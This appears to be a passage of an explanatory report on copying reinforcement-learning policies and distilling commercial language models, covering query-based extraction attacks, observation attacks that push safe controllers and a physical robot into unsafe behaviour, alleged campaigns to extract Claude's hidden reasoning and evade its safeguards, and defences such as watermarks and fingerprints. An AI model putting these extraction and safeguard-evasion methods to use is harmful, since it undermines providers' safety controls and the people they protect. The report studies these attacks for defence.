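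This is partly because the two teams set different standards. Chen and colleagues required a copy to match the target's return, whereas Behzadan and Hsu used copies that had not finished learning and needed them only to help choose disturbances. DQfD could also learn from rewards when the recordings were not enough.

Another possible reason is that the DQN student always takes the same action in a given state, while the PPO target chooses at random between actions. The student cannot reproduce that mixture of actions, so GAIL's discriminator can always find a difference. But this doesn't explain the failure with the ACER target, because ACER and PPO agents both choose at random.

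Zhuang and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker may not need to identify the target's training algorithm. They used behavioural cloning, which involves no reinforcement learning and so has no algorithm to match, and on three of their six tasks the copies came within a few per cent of the target's return. But the copies had the target's network architecture, which the attacker was not supposed to know. Returns varied more when the copies had deeper or narrower networks, so a mismatch in architecture may be a bigger problem than a mismatch in training algorithm.

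### Copying without knowing the environment

Zhuang and colleagues assumed that the attacker can send inputs to a policy, perhaps over a network, and read its actions. The attacker has no simulator, sees no rewards, and doesn't know what the input numbers stand for or how large they usually are.

An attacker who doesn't know which states occur in a task can collect useless data, because a policy returns an action for any input. In cart-pole, the software measures the pole's angle in radians and ends the episode at about 0.21. An attacker who thought the angle was in degrees might query angles of 5 or 10 and get back pushes for states that never occur. A student trained on those pushes would learn little about balancing a pole.

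The attack relies on a guess that a trained policy's actions depend on the details of the input in states it was trained on, but that it tends to respond more simply far outside them, for instance by always applying maximum force. Simple behaviour is easier to copy, so the attacker can look for inputs where copying is hard, which are more likely to resemble the training states.

It starts by drawing every input number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then repeats four steps:

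1. Query the target with inputs from the current bell curves.
2. Train a student on the answers by behavioural cloning.
3. Train a discriminator to tell the target's actions from the student's.
4. Move the bell curves towards the inputs where the discriminator recognises the target most easily, because those are the ones the student finds hard to copy.

In the fourth step, the attacker computes the new mean as a weighted average, Σws / Σw, where w is the weight of an input value s. For example, if the attacker queried one input at 0, 1 and 2, with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 3.2, the new mean would be (0.6 + 6.4)/4 = 1.75. The attacker updates the standard deviation with the same weights. When the search budget runs out, the attacker returns to the bell curves that were hardest to copy and trains a final student on fresh queries from them.

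To test the guess, Zhuang and colleagues created 600 sets of bell curves at various distances from the states the target actually met. The further away the curves were, the easier the target was to copy, with rank correlations between −0.78 and −0.84 on three tasks. The guess may not hold for planners, which compute every answer from scratch and so might be no easier to copy in impossible states than in normal ones.

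The table gives the copies' average returns as a percentage of the target's. The first three tasks involve simulated bodies that run or hop. The others involve a simulated robot arm, and the lowest possible return on those tasks is 0%.

| Task | Input numbers | 10 million queries | 50 million queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 11 | 96% | 97% |
| Walker2D | 17 | 97% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 40% | 64% |
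| Arm: reach a point | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Arm: pick up and place | 25 | 73% | 80% |
| Arm: slide an object to a target | 24 | 0% | 23% |

On Hopper, 5 million queries were enough to reach 98%, while the same number of random queries from a fixed bell curve reached at most 70%. The sliding task was hard to copy even though the attacker estimated the states well. The arm acts mainly at the start and then waits for the object to arrive, so most queries trained the student to wait.

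The arm policies came from independent contributors to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which makes them more realistic targets than policies trained for the experiment. But the standard starting curves happened to be close to the right answer, so Zhuang and colleagues made the problem harder by using curves with the true standard deviations and with means shifted three standard deviations from the true ones. An attacker would not know the true means or standard deviations, so the arm results don't fully test the search for an unknown range.

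The number of queries is the main practical obstacle. A controller that makes 20 decisions a second would need almost six days to answer 10 million queries, and about a month to answer 50 million. A policy that runs as a network service could answer much faster, but its owner might notice the traffic. If the owner updates the policy without changing the states it visits, the estimated curves still apply, so the outsider can reuse some of the work.

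Zhuang and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not use their copies to attack the targets. Their experiments therefore show that an outsider can obtain a working controller this way, but not that the copy would match the target closely enough to reveal its weaknesses.

### Attacking with another policy's demonstrations

An attacker may not need any demonstrations from its target. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that earn rewards while keeping to safety limits, such as a maximum speed. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and an environment for practising the same task. It never queries the target while preparing the attack. Once the target is running, the attacker can read and slightly alter the target's observations.

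The attacker builds three models from the recordings and its own practice. The first scores states by how much they differ from the recorded ones, much as GAIL's discriminator does. The second is a policy that learns the task while avoiding high-scoring states. The third predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker looks for a small change to the observation that would lead its own policy into a high-scoring state, then gives the target the altered observation.

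With the largest changes tested, the average number of unsafe steps in a 300-step episode rose from 0.1 to 257 for a simulated car in a corridor, and from 0 to 256 for a drone. In a driving simulator, the number of steps above the speed limit rose from 0.01 to 12 per episode, but the return hardly changed, so an owner who monitored only the return would have missed the speeding.

The attack did more harm than random changes of the same size in 12 of 15 conditions. Random changes did more harm in the other three, all of which used small or medium-sized changes. Random changes are therefore a serious baseline, and leaving them out is a weakness of Behzadan and Hsu's experiments.

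Fan and colleagues then ran a control that the earlier studies lacked. They used recordings of one policy to prepare attacks on another policy trained separately for the same task. Across 33 combinations of policies and disturbance sizes, the median attack did 1.03 times as much harm as one prepared with the target's own recordings. These attacks beat random noise in 25 of the 33 combinations, compared with 19 for attacks prepared with the target's own recordings. On the corridor task, attacks prepared with another policy's recordings worked even though those prepared with the target's own failed.

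In these tasks, the attack exploited what safe policies for the same task have in common rather than the peculiarities of one target. The attacker's policy is only a loose copy, since it learns from rewards and never trains directly on the recorded actions, so the result doesn't prove that Behzadan and Hsu's copies were unnecessary. But the result makes it more plausible that a separately trained agent would have achieved much of the same effect.

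*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes similar evidence from strategy games. Attacks designed for a DQN agent still worked well on A2C and PPO agents. Attacks designed for A2C also transferred, but had to disturb more steps. Keeping a policy secret may therefore offer limited protection if an attacker can train their own agent for the task or find published recordings of someone else's.

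Wu and colleagues also describe an attack that starts with demonstrations of what the attacker wants the target to do. The attacker then learns which false observations will make the target do it. The attack worked in simulated robot-arm and driving tasks without access to the target's network.

### Targets that are still learning

The targets in these experiments had all finished training. If an agent keeps learning after its release, a recording of its behavior mixes many policies, and the early ones include a lot of trial and error.

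Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, study this problem in a simple setting. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a situation, chooses an action and gets a reward, but its choice doesn't affect the next situation. An observer sees the learner's actions but not its rewards. Their method, Two-Phase Suffix Imitation, splits the record in two and imitates the later part.

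Suppose a learner with two actions makes 10,000 choices, picking the worse action in 25% of the first 2,000 and 1% of the rest. Dropping the first 2,000 choices from the record reduces the share of wrong choices from 5.8% to 1%. Dropping more could reduce it further, but would leave the student fewer examples. The best place to cut depends on how fast the learner improves, which an outsider may not know.

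*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) starts from the opposite idea, that a learner's experiments are informative. It studies whether an observer can infer how good a learner believes each action to be, without knowing exactly which learning algorithm it uses. For example, if a learner applies a softmax with temperature 1 to its estimates and picks one of two actions 73% of the time, it must value that action about 1 point more than the other, because ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. If it always picked the action it valued more, the observer would learn only which one that was. An observer who can estimate the learner's beliefs may be able to build a better policy than the one it watched, even if those beliefs are biased.

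So an agent that is still exploring is harder to clone, but may reveal more about what it has learned. Inferring this would be much harder in robotics than in bandit problems, though. In cart-pole, a push also changes every later state, so an observer would have to separate the learner's beliefs about rewards from its beliefs about what happens next.

### From simulations to a physical robot

Chen and colleagues expect their method to extend to robot navigation and motion control, but they measured accuracy and fidelity only in cart-pole. They also suggest that, if part of the state is hidden, an attacker can ignore that part and imitate the rest. This would often fail, just as a student cannot learn to search from an expert that already knows which door is right.

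Zhuang and colleagues used a simulated arm in the experiments they call real-world policy stealing. Fan and colleagues tested a physical robot, a small wheeled vehicle that drove around an indoor track. It left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, but in none of the 5 runs with random changes of the same size or the 20 runs without any changes.

The same experiment suggests how much a better copy would help an attacker, since an attacker with the target's weights has, in effect, a perfect copy. Fan and colleagues measured the share of each run that the robot spent breaking its speed or turning limits, or lost by leaving the track. Their attack raised this share to 65% with the attacker's own policy and 82% with the target's weights, but the second group had only five runs, so the difference could be due to chance. A simpler attack, which tries to change the target's actions as much as possible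 without considering which changes are dangerous, reached 35% with the attacker's policy and 84% with the target's weights. In this test, a faithful copy helped the simpler attack more.

The result covers one robot, one policy and one track, and it assumes the attacker has broken into the robot's software. The attacker altered the 130 numbers that the policy receives after another network has processed the camera image. The attacker didn't try to fool the camera itself, which would probably be harder because, as Wu and colleagues note, lighting and viewing angle can weaken adversarial examples in the physical world.

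Copying a commercial robot's policy would also require better recordings than a bystander could make. Someone who films a self-driving car can see how it moves, but not what its sensors send to the policy. A customer who owns the car is in a much better position to copy the policy because they could attach recording equipment to the car.

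## Is distilling a language model without permission the same kind of copying?

A customer of a commercial language model is better placed to copy it than the owner of a self-driving car is to copy the car, because every input and output passes through the customer's computer. The training step is the same as for cart-pole. Each response is a demonstration, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so training a student on the responses is behavioural cloning. But the customer usually sees only part of the expert's behaviour, and the student is already a capable model before the copying starts.

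### Answers without probabilities

Providers often return only the tokens, without their probabilities. If the expert picks each token at random according to its probabilities, the student's average log loss is still lowest when its probabilities equal the expert's, just as with forward KL divergence. But the student needs more data to learn them. Suppose the expert gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. A student with access to the probabilities would get these values immediately, while an estimate from 100 sampled answers would typically be off by 3 percentage points. The same passage rarely comes up 100 times, so the student has to pool evidence from similar ones.

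Random choice also weakens Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning, so halving the loss can take four times as many responses instead of twice as many.

A language model is easier to copy than a robot in one respect, because the student model can practise writing anywhere. This doesn't apply to agents that run commands and edit files, because the result of a command depends on a computer the student may not have access to.

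### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some providers show customers only a summary of it. This can hinder a copier more than missing probabilities. To multiply 47 by 86, a model might write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 4,042. A student that learns from the full text can copy each step, but one that sees only the question and "4,042" has to learn to produce the result in one step. The reasoning is part of the text so far, so hiding it hides part of the state. The hidden reasoning is privileged information, like the expert's knowledge of which door to open.

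Copiers have therefore tried to recover the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek asked Anthropic's model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This written reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but it can still be a good demonstration if its steps are valid.

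Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later, more systematic attempts. Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude put its reasoning in the visible reply. Another developer sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the developer built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

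### An open range of tasks

Cart-pole is one task with one return, so "100% of the target's score" has a clear meaning. No single score covers all of a language model's skills. A copier chooses which skills to copy, and the copy may come close to the target in programming but fall far short elsewhere.

The copier also has to choose prompts. Zhuang and colleagues' attacker had to search for realistic inputs, but a company with its own chatbot gets them from its customers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies, and saved at least some of those replies for training.

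By the same account, Xiaomi took its customers' sessions with its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude. This resembles DAgger, with Claude as the expert. Xiaomi also had Claude reconstruct the software environments developers had been working in, and a student model could practise in these.

Some of the traffic isn't imitation. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and the grades serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude to score training data and write tasks. A student trained only on grades or tasks doesn't copy Claude's actions, and could in principle become better than Claude at the task.

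### What such copying achieves

The best-known sceptical result comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which analysed open-source models trained on the answers of proprietary models such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved their style and their ability to follow instructions, but they still fell short on factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Paid human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses, so a copy could seem much better than it was. The paper concludes that a developer can protect its lead by training a powerful starting model. But if two developers' starting models are equally good, either can easily imitate the other's behaviour.

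Later results with reasoning models make the limit on problem solving look less firm. Thinking Machines Lab's student model, described earlier, learned from 400,000 expert solutions to solve most of a set of competition mathematics problems, though the lab estimated that another ten percentage points would have taken five times as much data. Two plausible reasons for the better results are demonstrations with worked reasoning and stronger starting models. The second would fit the 2023 conclusion well.

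Copiers have also tried much smaller datasets. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. By February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan were using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

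No comparable public measurements exist for the large unauthorised campaigns. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected, but it gives no scores or amounts of data.

In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026) but lack the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). Both claims can be true if a copy does well on popular tests and worse on everything else.

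### What the American companies and agencies allege

Three American companies went public with accusations in February 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and was using new methods to get around its defences, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. Google described an attack that, according to Lawfare, involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it accused seven:

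| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
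| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count given | |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. That is one every 100 seconds around the clock, which suggests automation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

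These numbers measure traffic, not training data. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Moonshot may have saved only some of the replies it passed on. If an exchange is one request and one reply, a single long programming session can contain dozens. So comparing Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with the 400,000 solutions in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment would be misleading.

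Anthropic identified the developers in its February report from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is good evidence of a deliberate campaign if the attribution is right, but outsiders can't check that without Anthropic's logs.

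The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation, though they don't estimate the full cost. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, notes that the $5.6 million figure had convinced investors that a leading model could be built very cheaply. Leaving out the expert's cost is a common problem in judging distillation.

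Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out well after the original R1, so they can't have contributed to it, though they could have contributed to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly, so learning from that model doesn't require getting around a provider's access restrictions.

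### How much of the narrowing gap does distillation explain?

The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

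The policy researcher Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "to create its model R1". Just Security argues only that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", and Anthropic argues only that those gains depend "in significant part" on American models.

The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't measure how much the data improved their models. Measuring that would require training the same starting model twice, once with the American models' answers and once with the best available substitute. Only the accused companies can do this with the data they collected.

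People on both sides also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports American restrictions on chip exports to China. It argues that distillation makes the restrictions look less effective than they are. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying Claude transcripts.

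### Terms of use and the law

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers routinely use it on their own models. But AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's terms of use restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. A customer who breaks such terms has at least broken a contract. Anthropic also doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

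Many of the most serious allegations concern how the copiers got access. Using stolen payment cards or access keys would normally be unlawful whatever the user did with the answers. It is less clear how far terms of use can restrict a company that buys its data. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had obtained them from services that passed users' requests to Claude. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and SenseTime may not have agreed to any terms when it bought the transcripts.

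Whether such copying is theft of intellectual property remains in dispute. US copyright law requires a human author, so a model's raw answers may not be protected by copyright. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

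Forwarding customers' requests raises a separate privacy problem. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent it conversations containing names, company data and other sensitive information. It thinks this was probably inconsistent with privacy laws and the companies' own terms.

New rules could also restrict ordinary research. In August, Microsoft (2026) posted a letter on open-weight models that warns policymakers not to confuse legitimate development techniques, including distillation, with misappropriation.

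### Which safeguards does a copy lose?

Anthropic wrote in February that copies are "unlikely to retain" its safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons, and in September that the safeguards do not transfer. Kratsios went further, saying distillation lets copiers deliberately strip out security protocols. A copy can keep a safeguard only if the safeguard is part of the model's behaviour rather than a separate system around it.

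Refusals are part of the model's behaviour, so a student could learn them from demonstrations. But a copier who wants programming skill sends programming prompts, which rarely lead to refusals, and has little reason to keep any refusals that occur. The student then has no examples of refusing a dangerous request, much as the cloned Mario player had no examples of standing right next to an obstacle. How the student responds to a dangerous request depends mainly on its earlier training and on any safety training its developer adds.

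The expert's caution could in theory pass to the student through harmless-looking data, as hidden traits sometimes do. This is less likely here because such transfer is usually much weaker when the two models start from different weights.

Developers can also add their own restrictions, so a copy can end up with different restrictions from the original rather than none. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects.

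Other safeguards lie outside the model. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous content. In May 2026, one blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Identity checks, account bans and regional restrictions depend on the company's control over its service. Cloning can't copy these safeguards because they aren't part of the policy the student learns. A copier could build similar checks for its own service, but if it releases the model's weights, people who run the model themselves can leave the checks out, as they can with any open-weight model, distilled or not.

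These outside safeguards don't always work for the original either. Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate that leading American companies use several layers of monitoring and prevention, "with mixed success". In the chikungunya case, the operator of the platform behind the request regained access to Claude within days of a ban. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so at least some users look for a less restricted alternative.

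Safeguards can also limit what a copier collects. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

Blocking dangerous demonstrations may not be enough. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation helped models gain dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the data contained little about those subjects. This is plausible, since better general reasoning helps with many tasks, but Anthropic has published no figures for it. An independent test could measure a student's dangerous skills, and how often it refuses to use them, before and after distillation. This would show whether distillation improved those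 skills and whether it also weakened safeguards the student already had.

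## Can an owner prevent or detect copying?

If a student matches a memoryless target's action probabilities π(a | s) in every state, the two produce every episode equally often and have the same average return. So an owner who reveals everything a policy does can't make a perfect imitation useless without also making the policy worse. The owner can only hide something that affects the policy's choices, make imitation harder, or prove afterwards that a suspected policy is a copy.

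### Random actions

An owner can make copying harder by making the policy less consistent. Piazza and Behzadan (2021), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, have a trained policy sometimes take slightly worse actions. In each state, the policy takes its best action with probability δ. Otherwise, it picks at random among the other actions whose value Q(s, a) is within ρ of the best action's value. If there are none, it takes the best action.

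Each replacement costs at most ρ, and replacements happen on average in at most a share 1 − δ of steps. Over N steps, the expected loss is therefore at most

N(1 − δ)ρ

For cart-pole with N = 500, δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 500 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 steps, or 1% of a perfect score. The bound relies on the network's estimates of action values, so the real loss can be larger if those estimates are wrong. Cart-pole tolerates a lot of randomness, though. With one variant of the rule and δ set to zero, the policy replaced 946 of 2,000 pushes and still kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in all ten test episodes.

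Piazza and Behzadan tested the defence by training DQfD students on protected demonstrations from cart-pole, Breakout and Space Invaders, and comparing them with students of the undisturbed policy. The students of the protected policies mostly scored lower early in training. This is evidence that the defence delays learning, but not that it does lasting harm. A DQfD student also learns from rewards, which can correct for bad demonstrations.

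With enough data, a student can average the noise away. Suppose it sees a cart-pole policy with δ = 0.9 act several times in nearly the same state. A single observation shows the wrong push at most 10% of the time, the majority of three at most 2.8%, and the majority of five at most 0.9%. A neural network does something similar when it pools neighbouring states. It learns that one push has a probability of about 0.9. If it then always takes the likelier push, it can be more consistent than the policy it copied.

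A lower δ makes the best action harder to identify, but a student may not need to, because every replacement action is nearly as good as the best one by the owner's estimate. A student that always took a replacement where one was available would lose at most Nρ, or 50 steps in the example.

Piazza and Behzadan calculate that an observer needs about 1/δ observations for each best action it collects. With δ = 0.9, collecting 5,000 best actions takes about 5,556 observations. This assumes that the observer can recognise a best action and return to a state to try again, so a real observer would need more. Foster and colleagues' results on random experts also suggest that more observations would be needed. Randomness can slow a copier down, but the demonstrations remain useful to it if the owner keeps the policy's performance high.

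### A hidden choice of expert

An owner can also hide which policy is acting. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, train several experts for the same task. One of them, picked at random, controls each episode from start to finish. An observer sees the states and actions but not the choice, so a memoryless clone learns a mixture of the experts in each state, like the student on the ring. Zhan and colleagues train the experts to make this mixture perform badly. Training maximises

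(average return of the ensemble) − β × (average return of its clone)

During training, a simulated clone stands in for the real one. At every step, it picks an expert and acts as that expert would.

They tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent starts on a random square and loses a point for every step until it reaches one corner. With two experts and β = 0.6, the ensemble's average return was −15.27 and its clone's was −45.18, while an optimal policy would get −9. The training objective subtracts β times the clone's return from the ensemble's, so the ensemble scores −15.27 + 0.6 × 45.18 = 11.8, compared with −9 + 0.6 × 9 = −3.6 for an optimal policy and its clone. The experts therefore learn to take detours and sometimes to stand still, so the owner's agent needs about 70% more steps than necessary.

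Hiding the choice of expert is not enough by itself. Ordinary ensembles, which Zhan and colleagues trained only to reach the goal and stopped before they were fully trained, gave no protection:

| Ensemble | Its return | Its clone's return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained against cloning, average of five runs | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Ordinary, stopped at a similar return | −16.74 | −16.67 |
| Ordinary, stopped much earlier | −44.59 | −44.52 |

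A student with memory can work out which expert it is watching. Suppose one expert goes left 90% of the time in certain squares and the other goes right 90% of the time. If the student thought both equally likely at first, one move to the left makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the first expert, and a second makes them 81 to 1. When the student acts alone, it can use the same memory to keep following one expert. Zhan and colleagues tried training an ensemble against a student with a recurrent network. In preliminary runs, the experts became either optimal or very bad, and the student did about as well as the ensemble in both cases. They conclude that a student with a powerful enough model should be able to imitate any policy.

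Even the gap for memoryless students may be smaller than it looks. Suppose every recorded episode continues until the agent reaches the goal. A student that matches the recorded frequency of each action in each square then visits each square as often as the ensemble does, so it needs the same number of steps on average. On the ring with n = 5, for example, a student of whole episodes needs about nine steps from the point opposite the goal, but only 1.3 from a point next to it, where the two experts average five. Over all starting points, the student and the experts both average five.

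With enough data, then, a clone can do worse than its ensemble only because some episodes never reach the goal. Zhan and colleagues' scoring may exaggerate the effect of these episodes. They describe calculating the expected number of steps from each square without a time limit, then capping the result at 100. A clone with a 10% chance of getting stuck forever would have an enormous expected number of steps, so it would score −100. If it otherwise needed ten steps, it would average about −19 in actual 100-step episodes.

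### Random answers to implausible queries

An attacker who sends a policy made-up inputs has to find out which ones are realistic, while the owner already knows. Zhuang and colleagues propose using this advantage by having the policy return a random action whenever any number in a query lies outside the range of its training data. They advise against refusing to answer, because the attacker could use refusals to find where the range ends.

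The defence was very effective against the researchers' own attack. After 50 million queries, it had cut the copy's return from 98% of the target's to 0% on the Hopper task, from 101% to 7% on Walker2D, and from 47% to 4% on HalfCheetah. Without the defence, the attacker's estimate of the realistic states moved 75–83% closer to the truth during the search, but with it, the estimate ended 6–9% further away than it began.

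This is partly because Walker2D's policy takes 17 numbers as input. If each number in a made-up query had an 80% chance of being in range, all 17 would be in range only about 2% of the time, so nearly all the attacker's early training data would be noise.

The defence does no harm when inputs are within the range covered in training, but real systems sometimes leave that range. A sensor may fail, or a gust of wind may tip a robot further than any simulated push did. A trained policy may act poorly in such a state, but a random action could be dangerous. An owner might use the defence only in a network service that customers use for testing, not in the machine itself.

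Random answers are also recognisable if the policy is otherwise deterministic, because repeating a query gives different answers. The owner could avoid this by always giving the same arbitrary answer to the same query. Neither method would stop someone who already has realistic states, such as a customer who records a robot at work.

Looking for suspicious patterns in the queries has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues list it as a possible defence but point out that their own attack uses only normal states, which makes it hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

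### Watermarks

If an owner can't prevent copying, evidence of it may still help in a legal dispute. In *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) provide such evidence with a watermark: they train the policy to respond in a prearranged way to a secret sequence of states.

The cart-pole watermark uses four trigger states that never occur in the ordinary task, with the cart 5 units from the centre and the pole leaning 25 degrees. The right push in each state leads to the next, and the fourth leads back to the first. Each right push earns 1 point, while a wrong push loses a point and ends the episode. Training switched to this watermark task for one episode after every ten episodes of ordinary cart-pole. The resulting policy scored a perfect 500 on both tasks. Three policies without the watermark also scored 500 on cart-pole, but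 only 1.4 to 2.8 on the watermark task.

A score of 500 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a deterministic policy repeats the same four choices. If an unmarked policy had an independent 50% chance of matching each choice, it would match all four one time in 16. A longer sequence would be more convincing but would take more training.

Chen and colleagues put this watermark into cart-pole agents trained with three algorithms and then copied the agents with GAIL. The copies matched the originals on cart-pole but failed the watermark task. This is expected, because ordinary demonstrations never visit the trigger states, so training never rewards the student for the prearranged pushes. Behzadan and Hsu had designed the watermark for cases where someone steals the network file itself, which contains the watermark because it contains all the weights.

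To survive imitation, a watermark has to affect behaviour that the copier will record. Temporal watermarks, which Chen and several of the same co-authors proposed in 2021, come closer to this. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) describes such a watermark as a sequence of states from the normal environment, chosen so that the policy's marked behaviour there does no harm. A verifier compares the suspect's action probabilities in those states with the original's. In principle, a student could learn the watermark from ordinary demonstrations. But the method changes the reward function and the training process, so it can't protect a policy that its owner has already trained. Verification also requires action probabilities, which many products don't reveal.

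### Fingerprints

Tekgul and Asokan's own method, FLARE, looks for weaknesses in a finished policy that other policies for the same task lack. Each fingerprint is a **mask**, a fixed pattern of small changes that the verifier can add to any input. The search favours masks that make the owner's policy choose a wrong action but don't affect five other policies trained with the same algorithm.

To test a suspect agent, a trusted third party adds a mask to its inputs for 40 steps of an episode and compares its actions with those of the owner's policy on the same altered inputs. If they agree at least half the time, that mask counts as a vote for "stolen", and the majority vote across up to ten masks decides the verdict. The third party needs to observe only the agent's actions but must be able to alter its inputs. The test also temporarily impairs the agent, by an average of 2% of the possible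 loss in Ms. Pac-Man and 22% in Pong.

FLARE identified unmodified copies of all six agents tested, which Tekgul and Asokan had trained on these two games with three algorithms. It flagged no independent policy as a copy. But for each agent, five of the 15 independent policies had been used to find the masks, so they were almost certain to pass. The other ten were trained with different algorithms from the agent's. That leaves 60 fair comparisons without an error, and even if these were statistically independent, the true error rate could still be about 5%. The main test also included no new policy trained with the same algorithm as the original, which is probably the hardest kind to tell apart from a copy.

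A thief might try to remove a fingerprint by training the stolen policy a little further. The table shows the result after 200 more episodes, with the loss given as a share of the gap between the stolen policy's return and the worst possible return.

| Stolen agent | Votes for "stolen", out of 10 | Loss of performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong, A2C | 10 | 0% |
| Pong, DQN | 9 | 0% |
| Pong, PPO | 9 | 0% |
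| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 6 | 0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | 2 | 87% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | 3 | 51% |

The two agents that escaped detection had become much worse at the game. Tekgul and Asokan therefore count FLARE as robust, since a thief gains little from a policy that plays badly. But a more skilful thief might evade detection without making the policy much worse.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its inputs, was a more serious problem. It removed the fingerprints from the Pong DQN agent without lowering its score. When the owner had used adversarial training before making the fingerprints, the fingerprints survived the thief's attempt to remove them in Pong. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best agent from the thief's retraining was still detected, and the final agent escaped detection but performed much worse.

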